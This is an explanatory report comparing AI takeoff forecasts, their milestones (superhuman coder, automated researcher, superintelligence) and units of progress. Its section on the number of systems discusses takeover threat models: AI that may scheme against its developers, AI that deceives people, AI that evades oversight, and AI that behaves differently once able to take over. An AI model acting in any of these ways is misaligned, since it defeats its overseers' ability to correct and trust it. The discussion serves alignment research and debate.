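# Comparing AI takeoff forecasts that use different milestones and units of progress

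## What a takeoff forecast measures and why forecasts are hard to compare

In writing about the future of AI, takeoff is the period between AI that can automate all or much of AI research and AI far beyond human ability. A takeoff forecast estimates how long that period will last, or how far AI will advance during it. An older definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in every area, to superintelligence. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls both "AGI" and "superintelligence" "very slippery" terms, and much of the difficulty in comparing forecasts comes from that vagueness.

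Three published results look like answers to the same question:

- Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, the research supplement to a scenario called *AI 2027*, give a median of about one year from a "superhuman coder" to superintelligence. A superhuman coder is AI that does the best engineer's coding work, much faster and in many copies.
- Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), put the chance at about 60% that more than three years of AI progress will fit into less than one.
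- Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, has a median of six orders of magnitude of "effective compute" in the first year after AI fully automates research inside an AI company.

A year appears in all three but is used differently in each. Explaining the difference requires some background on where AI progress comes from.

### Computing power, software and the feedback loop

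AI improves partly because developers use more computing power, or compute, through more and better chips and larger training runs. It also improves because developers get more out of the compute they have. Forecasters call this second source software, which includes algorithms, training data, further training of a finished model, and techniques that let a model spend longer on a problem. Forethought assumes that each source accounts for half of recent progress.

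Automation would affect hardware and software progress at different speeds. A developer can use a better training algorithm almost immediately, but a better chip design helps only once factories can produce it in quantity, which takes a long time. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore concentrate on software.

The feedback loop begins when AI does the research that improves AI software. Better software lets the developer run more copies of the AI, or faster or more capable ones, on the same chips. This amounts to a larger research staff, which improves the software further, and the cycle repeats. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that this could become a runaway process.

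Software progress could also slow down. Improvements get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and experiments need compute, which does not grow just because there are more researchers. Forethought summarizes the balance with *r*, the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software takes less time than the one before it if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1.

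In Forethought's formula, the time for the next doubling is the time for the last one multiplied by 2 to the power *p*(1/*r* − 1), where *p* measures how much extra parallel labour helps. At the median values, *r* = 1.2 and *p* = 0.3, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. If *r* were 0.6 instead, each would take about 15% more. These percentages are this report's own calculations and hold *r* constant, whereas Forethought has it fall towards zero as software nears its limits. Forethought's range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6, so its evidence is compatible with progress speeding up or slowing down, though it thinks a speed-up is somewhat more likely.

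Erdil and Barnett expect a smaller gain. As Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise their argument, *r* is probably near or below 1 once you account for the need for experiments and data. Erdil and Barnett also argue that even if *r* started higher, it would soon drop, and efficiency would improve less than tenfold in total. Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree and think *r* will probably stay well above 1.

By late 2026 there was direct evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. In November the evaluation organisation METR estimated that the developer Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues interpret this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their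 model had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound is still an open question. A speed-up of 1.7 times is strong evidence that AI now does a good deal of useful research, but it doesn't settle the value of *r*, which describes what happens to the pace later, when AI does all the research and compute has stopped growing.

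### Orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. Suppose training a model once took 10,000 chips for a month, and a new algorithm produces an equally good model with 1,000 chips in the same time. Software has added one OOM of effective compute, which is the computing power the older methods would have needed for the same performance. If the developer still uses all 10,000 chips, it can train a model that would once have taken 100,000.

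Each order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so a forecast of six OOMs of effective compute (a factor of 1,000,000) is 1,000 times larger than a forecast of three (a factor of 1,000). This ratio doesn't measure how much more capable the resulting AI would be, which is harder to determine.

### Why the three results do not line up

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long a fixed amount of AI progress will take, while Forethought and Redwood Research estimate how much progress will happen in a fixed period. Both kinds of forecast describe the speed of progress, but comparing them requires measuring the fixed amount in the first kind, and there is no agreed way to do that.

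| | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Forethought | Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start point | Superhuman coder | AI that fully automates AI research | Full automation of AI research in one company |
| End point | Superintelligence | None; counts progress within a year | None; stops after one year |
| Unit | Calendar time | Years of AI progress at recent rates | OOMs of effective compute |
| Main assumptions | No increase in training compute | Constant compute; no pauses for safety or legal checks | People go as fast as possible; the gain comes from software |
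| Headline | Median of about 1 year | About 60% chance of more than 3 years' progress | Median of about 6 OOMs |

The choice of starting point alone can change a forecast's result by months. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Their median dates are July 2027 for AI that matches the best human researchers and April 2028 for superintelligence. Redwood Research treats the July milestone as the point at which AI research in *AI 2027* becomes fully automated. By that definition, four of the thirteen months in the *AI 2027* takeoff pass before Redwood Research would start measuring (own arithmetic from these dates). Forethought also starts from full automation, but thinks that AI meeting its definition is probably closer to the superhuman coder, so two forecasts that start from "full automation" can start from noticeably different AI.

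Forecasts also differ in their end points. Forethought's and Redwood Research's headline forecasts don't depend on whether three years of progress, or six OOMs, is enough to reach superintelligence. Forecasters who do name an end point choose different ones. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. *AI 2027* uses a higher bar for superintelligence, which has to be *vastly* better than the best human at every cognitive task. Loose definitions of the starting point also make forecasts harder to compare. Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a milder kind of AGI in mind, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it would under a stricter definition.

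Forecasts also differ in their units. Forethought's "year of progress" includes gains from both compute and software. Its model holds compute constant, so all the gains must come from software, and three years of progress in one year means six years of *software* progress in one year. Converting orders of magnitude (OOMs) into years requires another assumption. Forethought estimates that effective compute has recently grown roughly tenfold a year, so six OOMs equal six years. Redwood Research uses roughly fifteenfold, so six OOMs equal about five years. The one-year difference is tolerable, but it comes from a disagreement about the recent past, separate from any disagreement about the future.

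Compute will probably keep growing during a takeoff, so forecasts that hold it fixed are conservative, as Forethought says of its own. But Forethought also assumes that nobody pauses to understand what is happening or to make sure that the AI is safe, and Redwood Research assumes that people go as fast as they can. A company that stopped to examine each new system would progress more slowly than either forecast predicts.

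Forethought's rough calculation gave about a 20% chance, on its model, of a takeoff faster than the *AI 2027* median. That places *AI 2027* towards the fast end of Forethought's range, but the ranges are very wide. Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence that runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and Forethought advises readers to take at most one significant figure of its results seriously. Milestones can also change between forecasts from the same group. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the *AI 2027* forecast, uses "automated coder" as its coding milestone and requires superiority at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, whereas the earlier forecast required it at every one.

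### Why the number of systems matters

Much of the interest in takeoff speed comes from a dispute about how many chances people will have to solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what its developers intend.

One side expects researchers to make progress by iteration, finding faults in systems too weak to do irreparable harm, correcting them, and applying what they learn to the next system. Several people state this view in a 2026 online discussion of the question. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, expects experiments and trial and error to teach researchers a lot. Sam Marks adds that AI may try to deceive people before it is any good at it, which would give them some chances to respond.

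Josh Clymer's essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) extends the argument to the takeoff itself. Developers would first build AI that they can trust with research tasks that take about a year. That AI would help build a slightly more capable successor, the successor would build another, and nobody would have to align a system vastly smarter than themselves at any step. Clymer concedes that the first AI must be trustworthy, and that AI able to do such research might already be scheming against its developers. A critic replying to the essay doubted that people could check the AI's work, because it is hard to tell whether a proposed change makes an AI more obedient or better at escaping oversight.

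The other side holds that humanity gets no second try with the first system able to take over. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that failure on the first really dangerous attempt is fatal, and *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) gives the fullest version of his argument. Yudkowsky accepts that earlier systems teach people something, but he argues that every experiment humanity survives involves AI that could not have killed everyone, while the lessons have to hold for AI that could. An AI that reasons well may also recognise when it has become able to take over, and behave differently. Similarly, someone who is honest with ten dollars may still steal a billion, because they can work out when stealing is worth it.

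Yudkowsky's main engineering example is the Mars Observer, a NASA probe that went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. NASA had flown earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics very well. The most likely cause was fuel and oxidiser vapour that leaked past a valve and built up over eleven months in zero gravity. Tests on the ground could not fully reproduce those conditions. The analogy shows that experience and careful testing can fall short on a new mission, but not how far short they would fall with AI. One participant in the same discussion described the whole disagreement as quantitative, a matter of how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still be true of the dangerous one.

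The argument for iteration depends more on the number of systems than Yudkowsky's argument does. Iteration needs several systems, each around long enough for people to find its faults and apply what they learn, so the argument is much weaker if there are only one or two. Yudkowsky's argument still applies when there are many, because a long series of harmless systems still ends in a first dangerous one. But a smaller step between the last harmless system and the first dangerous one might make the lessons less likely to fail.

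Christiano's more recent position shows why calendar time alone is not enough to compare forecasts. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expects better grading of AI behaviour in training to help for the next few model generations, but he doesn't give any single current approach more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence. Those few generations could take several years at an ordinary pace, or a few months in a fast takeoff.

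Neither months nor OOMs give the number of systems directly. Suppose effective compute grows by six OOMs in a year, at an even pace. If developers bring in a new system after every OOM, there are six systems, with about two months to examine each. If they wait for two OOMs, there are three, with four months each (own arithmetic). In an accelerating takeoff, the later and more capable systems would come closer together, leaving the least time to test the systems that most need testing. Development also may not produce a clear series of separate systems. Redwood Research notes that training runs would have to get shorter to fit enough generations into the year, while in the *AI 2027* scenario developers mostly stop training from scratch after the superhuman coder and keep improving what they have. The dispute calls for a count of *evaluable systems*, meaning AI systems that differ enough from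 their predecessors to need testing and exist long enough for people to test them before a successor is in use.

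## Start points: from automated coding to fully automated AI research

Forecasters can choose start points that are years apart. In *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, a 2026 post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns people who expect powerful AI within a few years that changing how they define it could easily double or triple their median forecast.

### AGI and shares of tasks

Many forecasts start from AGI, the vaguest of the start points. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI policy writer Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already met this definition, but many people disagreed, including Cotra in a January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence. Others use the term for something much stronger. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* discusses a prediction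 of AI that is more skilled than the most capable humans, works alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A takeoff that starts from Ball's AGI would have begun in 2025, well before AI with those abilities existed. AI Futures Project now mostly avoids the term, using it only to refer loosely to a group of milestones.

Spelling out the milestone doesn't always help, because people respond strongly to the wording. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, which AI Futures Project cites, the median date for "unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task" was 2047. The median for "all human occupations becoming fully automatable" was 69 years later, in 2116. Machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. The answers also changed a great deal when the survey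 asked for the chance of a milestone by a given year instead of the year for a given chance. Since experts' answers can differ by decades on nearly identical milestones, comparing one forecaster's median for "AGI" with another's for "full automation" is not very informative.

Counting automated tasks is one way to define a start point more precisely. In his 2023 Full Takeoff Model, Tom Davidson split AI software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute developers would need to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. With his original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and with newer data the model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

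The 20% start point is early. If AI instantly did tasks that had taken up a fifth of researchers' time, the work would go only 1.25 times as fast (own arithmetic). The percentage also depends on how the forecaster divides research into tasks.

### Automated coding

Later forecasts start from particular jobs inside an AI company. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide software research into experiment selection (thinking up experiments, deciding which to run and interpreting the results) and experiment implementation (writing, running and monitoring the code). They expect AI to master implementation first, because there is plenty of code to learn from and code is easier to check than research judgement.

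Their start point, the superhuman coder (SC), covers only implementation. An AI system is an SC if it meets these conditions:

- With 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers.
- On average, each agent finishes the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's top coder.
- The agents have a wide enough range of expertise to do the same for other top coders with different skills.

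A company with 1,000 researchers could therefore run 30,000 agents, which together would do as much coding as 900,000 copies of its top coder (own arithmetic, assuming the work divides up perfectly). Speed here means the rate of finishing tasks, so an agent that thinks no faster than a person could still qualify if it made far fewer false starts. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the coding part of a project would go about 100 times as fast, but software progress as a whole only five times as fast. Experiments would still take time to run, and people would still have to decide what to try next.

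In December 2025 the AI Futures Project switched to a weaker coding milestone, the automated coder (AC). An AI qualifies if a leading AI company today could remove all its human coders, give the AI 5% of its compute, and still work as fast as it would with the coders and no AI. Because the comparison is with a present-day company, the milestone doesn't get harder to reach if companies hire more coders.

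An AC has to match the company's existing coding staff, while an SC has to match a staff of only top coders, 30 times as large and 30 times as fast. That is at least 900 times as much coding labour (own arithmetic). Yet in a mid-2026 update, AI Futures Project describes the SC as "similar but somewhat stronger". The two descriptions are compatible if coding ability is the hard part and if more copies and higher speed follow soon after.

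AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) restates the AC test as whether the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI that is only slightly more useful than the engineers can pass this test and still speed up coding greatly, because people and AI together can do far more than either alone. In the mid-2026 update, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that coding at the AC milestone would go 20 times as fast as without AI, compared with about twice as fast at the time. The group's full model gave 32 times.

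A reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) asked how anyone would know that the milestone had been reached, since there may be no moment when companies clearly prefer to lay off their engineers. The same question applies to most of the start points in this section. A company that benefits from both people and AI has no reason to remove either to test whether a milestone has been reached, so forecasters have to infer the date from indirect evidence, such as surveys of how much faster engineers work with AI.

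### Automated research

The next milestone adds experiment selection. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2025 forecast, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does the whole job of the best human AI researcher and meets the same 30-fold requirements for numbers and speed as the SC. Coding is part of that job, so the SC cannot arrive after the SAR.

They give a 15% chance that the first SC is already an SAR, because coding might be the last skill that AI needs. They give a 55% chance that the SC's training won't have taught it some research skills. Developers would then have to build new training tasks, such as predicting the result of an experiment before running it. They give the remaining 30% to a deeper scientific obstacle. For example, a researcher may need to learn from much less data than a coder does, or research may be too hard to grade for existing training methods to work.

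In tests in early 2026, AI agents made much more progress on coding than on research. For Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt had teams of AI agents work on large software projects with easily checked results. They did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. On a difficult AI research task, improving something people had already optimised well, they made from a few days' to a little over a week's progress. Greenblatt attributes the difference mostly to weak ideas and poor choices about which to pursue. These are one person's estimates from a handful of tasks, and the research task left little room for improvement. The gap may have been closing by mid-2026. AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which the newer model Opus 5 matched expert humans at research judgement, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

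In December 2025 AI Futures Project changed its definition of SAR. The new definition separates coding from "research taste", which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. To qualify, an AI placed in a present-day company must use no more than 1% of the company's compute to supply as much research taste as the company's human researchers would if each were as skilled as the best of them. It must also qualify as an AC using no more than 5% of the compute. Coding gets the larger share because companies currently spend more human labour on it.

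The December SAR no longer has to be 30 times as numerous or 30 times as fast. It needs only one nine-hundredth of the research labour that the April version required (own arithmetic), so it should arrive sooner. It could also arrive before the SC, because an AI with excellent research taste that could write only as much code as today's staff would be an SAR by the December definition but far from an SC. The rule that the SC comes no later than the SAR therefore holds only for the April definitions, and the meaning of a time "from SC to SAR" depends on which definition of SAR the forecaster uses.

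Forethought starts from ASARA, short for "AI systems for AI R&D automation". It acknowledges that full automation is vague on its own, since a company could replace each researcher with one slightly better AI or with a million much better ones. It settles on replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. These AIs won't necessarily finish tasks 30 times as fast, because they may still have to wait for experiments to run.

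Davidson and Houlden place ASARA below the April SAR. The two are equally numerous and fast, but each SAR matches the company's best researcher, and Davidson and Houlden expect that researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones. They think ASARA is probably closer to the SC. It is clearly stronger than an SC in one respect, because it has to do every part of a researcher's job, including choosing experiments. ASARA and the SC may speed up research by similar amounts, but only ASARA could replace all of the company's human researchers.

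The same paper also describes its starting systems as matching top human experts in every part of AI research, which would make ASARA nearly the same as the April SAR. The weaker description better fits the paper's economic calculation of the initial speed-up, because it counts only the extra numbers and speed.

### Which activities a "superhuman AI researcher" must cover

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), the software engineer Steve Newman argued that AI development involves much more than designing and running experiments. People also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. Specialised fields such as law may need their own experts. Some of this work will be harder for AI than the rest.

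Newman's objection relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a process left at its old pace limits how much the whole can speed up. If 1% of the work stays at its old pace, the whole process can never go more than 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect research to go 25 times as fast with an SAR and 2,000 times as fast with superintelligence. The work left at the old pace would have to be under 4% of the total in the first case and under 0.05% in the second (own arithmetic).

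Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of the objection. Suppose that implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up at all. AI that chose much better experiments could still more than double the rate of progress, because each experiment would teach researchers more. Newman replied that research has many different parts, and better choices in one won't always make up for delays in another. He also expected AI to be late in learning to choose experiments well.

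Greenblatt, who is not an author of *AI 2027*, responded that Newman had misunderstood the milestones. In his reading, each milestone depends on the AI's weakest relevant ability. An SC has to outperform research engineers at all pure engineering work, and an SAR has to outperform human researchers at everything that would otherwise hold research back. He first said that an SAR would have to be better than humans at "basically everything except vision", but later softened this to being probably competitive with the best experts at nearly everything and better than them at the core research work.

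Lifland agreed that the definition covers everything researchers and engineers at AI companies currently do to make AI better at AI research. He preferred to treat data collection separately, and admitted he hadn't put much effort into deciding exactly which activities to include.

Newman accepted the correction in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone. But the broad definition makes the milestones harder to reach, because people will have to build an SAR that is good at nearly everything without an SAR to help them. Newman said this might lead him to expect each milestone to take longer.

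Newman and Lifland still disagreed about how evenly AI's abilities would develop. Lifland expects coding to be only a little ahead of other skills. Coding tasks that take a person months are often vague and may lack intermediate results that are easy to check, so training AI to do them could be almost as hard as training it to do research. If so, an SC would already be close to an SAR. Newman remained unsure how fast AI would improve at messy real-world work, and whether research could speed up so much with roughly fixed supplies of compute, data and human experts. Even a perfect researcher needs compute to run experiments, so the definition of an SAR doesn't settle the question about compute.

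The definition of SAR also affects how to read a takeoff forecast. On Newman's original, narrower reading, an SAR arrives earlier and people still have to do some of the work afterwards. On the reading that Greenblatt and Lifland share, that work has to be automated first, so the SAR milestone comes later and leaves less time for the takeoff after it. Two people could therefore agree on the date of superintelligence and still disagree about how long the takeoff from SAR lasts.

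### Definitions based on removing people

Some forecasters define full automation of AI research by how much progress would slow without human staff, rather than by a list of skills. Cotra counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls this number "pretty arbitrary". Greenblatt uses a stricter threshold of about 5%.

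In *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, Cotra also defines a series of thresholds that apply to any part of the economy:

- **Adequacy:** AI can make some progress with no people at all, however slowly. Farming has never reached this point. Tractors and other machines are essential to modern harvests, but without people they would just sit in the fields.
- **Parity:** Removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people would. People may still be better at many important tasks.
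- **Supremacy:** Removing the people would speed progress up. Chess is already like this, because a person working with a strong chess program can only defer to it or make its moves worse.

In early 2026 Cotra thought that AI had probably not reached adequacy in AI research. She expected that a company run entirely by AI agents would get badly stuck within weeks, but she wasn't certain. She added that adequacy would be hard to notice, since no company would hand over its research to AI that could only just manage it. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The last step is short because, at parity, AI would supply the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of today's thousands. Greenblatt gave her median date for parity in AI research as early 2030 and his own as early 2031.

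His version of parity is slightly different, because he compares firing the people with going back to the AI of 2020. By "people" he means everyone who can program or has done machine-learning research. The AC test is much the same comparison, limited to coding, so an AC is roughly AI that has reached parity in coding.

A company can reach parity while its people are still very important. If AI makes the company's research *m* times as fast, removing the AI cuts its pace by a fraction 1 − 1/*m*. At a 1.7-fold speed-up, that is about 41%, so the company would have reached parity only if losing its people cut its pace by less than that. At a fivefold speed-up, removing the AI would cut the pace by 80%, so the company could be at parity even if losing its people cut it by three-quarters. Once AI speeds research up by more than about a third, Cotra's 25% threshold is stricter than parity (all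 own arithmetic).

The choice of threshold may matter less if AI is improving quickly. Redwood Research reports that Greenblatt gives a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028 and perhaps a 26% chance of full automation at the 5% threshold. Any AI that meets the threshold for full automation also meets the one for parity, so these figures imply an 87% chance of full automation by the end of 2028 if AI reaches parity by then (own arithmetic). Greenblatt warns that his estimates change when he thinks further, but he evidently expects little time between the two milestones. Cotra's warning that definitions can double or triple a forecast applies more to milestones that are further apart.

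Subtracting median dates is an unreliable way to measure the gap between milestones. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive work are about 3.5 years apart. But if parity arrives before 2035, his median for the time between them is about 1.75 years. Each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, which pushes the later median date back by more than the typical gap.

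### Applying the definitions to one company

An imaginary present-day AI company has AIs that write all its code but are bad at choosing experiments. It uses 5% of its compute to run ten coding agents for each human researcher, and each agent finishes coding tasks ten times as fast as the top coder. People and AIs together do research four times as fast as the people would without AI. If the people left, the AIs would waste most of the compute on poor experiments, and progress would fall to 30% of its current pace. These numbers are invented for illustration.

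| Milestone | What it requires | Has the company reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Some progress without people | Yes, at 30% of the current pace |
| Automated coder | AI coders match the human coding staff working without AI | Yes |
| Parity | Losing the AI costs more than losing the people | Yes, narrowly: 75% against 70% |
| Superhuman coder | 30 agents per researcher, each 30 times as fast as the top coder | No, only ten agents, each ten times as fast |
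| ASARA | 30 AIs per researcher, equally capable and thinking 30 times as fast | No, they choose experiments badly |
| SAR, December 2025 | An automated coder with the research taste of an all-star staff | No |
| SAR, April 2025 | The best researcher's whole job, with 30 times the numbers and speed | No |
| Full automation, 25% threshold | Less than 25% slower without people | No, 70% slower |
| Full automation, 5% threshold | About 5% slower without people | No |
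| Supremacy | Faster without people | No |

The rows are not a strict sequence. If the AIs were even worse at choosing experiments, so that progress without people fell to 10% of the current pace, the company would no longer be at parity. It would still have an automated coder, because that milestone doesn't depend on how well the AIs choose experiments.

Now suppose the company improves only its coding agents, until it has 30 per researcher and each is 30 times as fast as the top coder. It has then reached the superhuman coder milestone, where takeoff starts in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. In Forethought's forecast, takeoff starts at ASARA, when the AIs can also match the company's ordinary researchers at choosing experiments, with the same advantage in numbers and speed. The April 2025 SAR milestone requires them to match the company's best researcher at this. Any new AI systems the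 company builds between the superhuman coder and ASARA would count as part of the takeoff in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, but would come before it in Forethought's.

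## End points: what forecasters mean by superintelligence

The forecast length of a takeoff also depends on the end point. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median dates give a takeoff of eight months if it ends with AI far better than any person at AI research, and thirteen months if it ends with AI far better than any person at every cognitive task.

End points differ in how far the AI must surpass people at a task and in how many tasks it must do at that level. The table lists the main end points, roughly from easiest to hardest to reach.

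| End point | Height | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median | AI research |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence (ASI) in the AI Futures Model | Twice as far above the best person as the best is above the median professional | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
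| ASI in *AI 2027* | Twice as far above the best person as the best is above the median professional | Every cognitive task |
| Supremacy in AI production | Good enough that people only slow the work down | All the work of making and running AI, including physical work |

Either a SIAR or a TED-AI could come first, because a SIAR has to surpass people by more than a TED-AI does, but only in one field. An AI could be a SIAR and still draft contracts worse than a good lawyer. AI Futures Project lists SIAR first, but its model derives general abilities from research abilities only very roughly.

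### The "twice the gap" rule

The SIAR in *AI 2027* has the same 30-fold advantages in speed and numbers as the April 2025 SAR, but is much more skilled. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* quotes a passage from the scenario in which each copy is "twice as far" above the greatest human genius as that genius is above an ordinary researcher at a top AI company.

To measure "twice as far", Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the value of researchers' labour, ignoring delays such as waiting for compute, and count the difference in doublings. They chose doublings because they think researchers' abilities roughly follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the value instead of adding to it.

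Suppose the best researcher's labour is worth 8 times the median researcher's, a gap of three doublings. A SIAR exceeds the best researcher by twice that gap, or six doublings, so its labour is worth 64 times the best researcher's. If the gap were measured by subtraction instead, it would be 7, and a SIAR's labour would need to be worth only 22 times the median researcher's, which is less than three times the best researcher's (own arithmetic).

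The full definition also includes a second explanation of the rule, which doesn't match the first. In it, the SIAR's lead over the best researcher equals the best researcher's lead over the median one, plus two doublings. If the best researcher leads the median by three doublings, the SIAR leads the best researcher by five, which makes it 32 times better. The table shows both readings for several gap sizes (own arithmetic).

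| Best researcher's labour, relative to the median's | SIAR relative to the best: twice as many doublings | SIAR relative to the best: two more doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 times | 11 times | 13 times |
| 4 times | 16 times | 16 times |
| 6.25 times | 39 times | 25 times |
| 8 times | 64 times | 32 times |

The two readings agree only if the best researcher is worth exactly four median ones. If the best researcher is worth more than that, "two more doublings" is the easier end point to reach. If every doubling took the same time, AI would get from the best researcher's level to SIAR in five-sixths of the time required under the other reading if the best researcher is worth 8 median ones, and in two-thirds of the time if the best is worth 64 (own arithmetic).

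Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. For research taste alone it was 3.25 times, and they used this smaller figure because engineering would no longer be scarce by then. They squared it to get an SIAR about 10 times better than an SAR. Squaring gives twice as many doublings, so their calculation follows the first reading.

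By mid-2026 the group's estimates of the taste gap had risen to between about 4 and 4.35, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The two readings coincide at 4, so the ambiguity now makes little difference to the SIAR milestone. But forecasters also moved the end point when they revised their view of human researchers, because raising the estimate from 3.25 to 4 raises the bar from about 10 times the best researcher to 16 times (own arithmetic).

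In December 2025 AI Futures Project restated the rule as a formula that excludes the second reading. The formula measures how far a researcher is from the average of a group in standard deviations. A SIAR must be twice as many standard deviations above the best researcher as the best researcher is above the median. If the best researcher is one in a thousand, that person is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and a SIAR is about 9.3 above it (own arithmetic). The new SIAR, like the new SAR, no longer needs to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous.

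### From AI research to all cognitive tasks

TED-AI has to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In AI Futures Project's test for this, an AI with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare must be able to automate 95% of the present-day jobs that people in the United States do remotely. It doesn't have to do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI computing power.

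In a footnote to his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt worries that this test is weaker than its designers intended. He would also require that an employer prefer the AI to the top human expert in any reasonably important field of research, leaving aside physical work. Without this requirement, an AI could pass by doing jobs only as well as the people who have them now, who are rarely top experts. It could also pass without being able to do the hardest scientific jobs, since those could be among the 5% that the test leaves out.

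Some of AI Futures Project's charts label TED-AI as "AGI". Many other forecasters treat AGI as the start of takeoff, but in these charts AGI comes after AI has fully automated AI research, when much of the takeoff may already be over.

In the AI Futures Model, a superintelligence must cover the same range of tasks as TED-AI and meet the "twice the gap" rule. The rule depends on the median professional, but professions differ in size and selectivity. AI Futures Project therefore imagines training everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, for the profession, and uses the median of that group. In a highly selective profession, this median is probably well below the real one, which widens the gap to the best person and increases how far the AI must surpass that person.

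*AI 2027*'s definition of superintelligence also compares the best person with a whole profession, whereas its SIAR milestone uses the staff of one company. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median machine-learning professional is only slightly better than the worst researcher at a leading AI company. If that worst researcher is as far below the company's median as the best is above it, the best researcher is nearly twice as far above the profession's median as above the company's. In the example with a gap of three doublings, a SIAR is six doublings above the best researcher, while superintelligence is nearly twelve above in AI research alone (own arithmetic).

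They think gaining this extra height takes a little less than another jump the size of the one from SAR to SIAR. Extending the AI's ability to all other cognitive tasks takes about half a jump, because they expect much of its skill at AI research to carry over. By their estimate, a SIAR mostly needs more height to become superintelligent, even though the two milestones seem to differ mainly in breadth. Someone who expects less skill to carry over would put superintelligence further away.

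"Every cognitive task" is a later end point than "virtually all" because its date depends on the slowest skill to develop. If 100 separate skills each had a 99% chance of reaching the required level by a certain year, and they developed independently, there would be a 37% chance that all 100 would be ready by then, but a chance of over 99.9% that at least 95 would be (own arithmetic). Real skills tend to improve together, which makes the difference smaller, but one slow skill could still delay the "every" milestone for years.

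Taken literally, "every" also makes the *AI 2027* milestone impossible to reach. Many people already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no AI can be far better at it than the best of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the definition only "roughly", and the later wording avoids the problem.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people across a very broad range of tasks. For a single AI working alone, this would often be a higher bar than beating the best person. But one route the paper considers is a large collective of cooperating AI systems. Thousands of copies of a TED-AI, none of them better than the best human expert, might together outperform a large organisation. They would then be superintelligent by this description but not by the "twice the gap" rule, which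 each copy has to meet by itself.

### Adding physical work

Cotra's "supremacy in AI production" milestone includes work that the other end points leave out. In her Planned Obsolescence post on six milestones, AI production means the whole supply chain for AI, including chips, the factories and machines that make them, and power plants. AI reaches supremacy when this whole supply chain would go faster without people.

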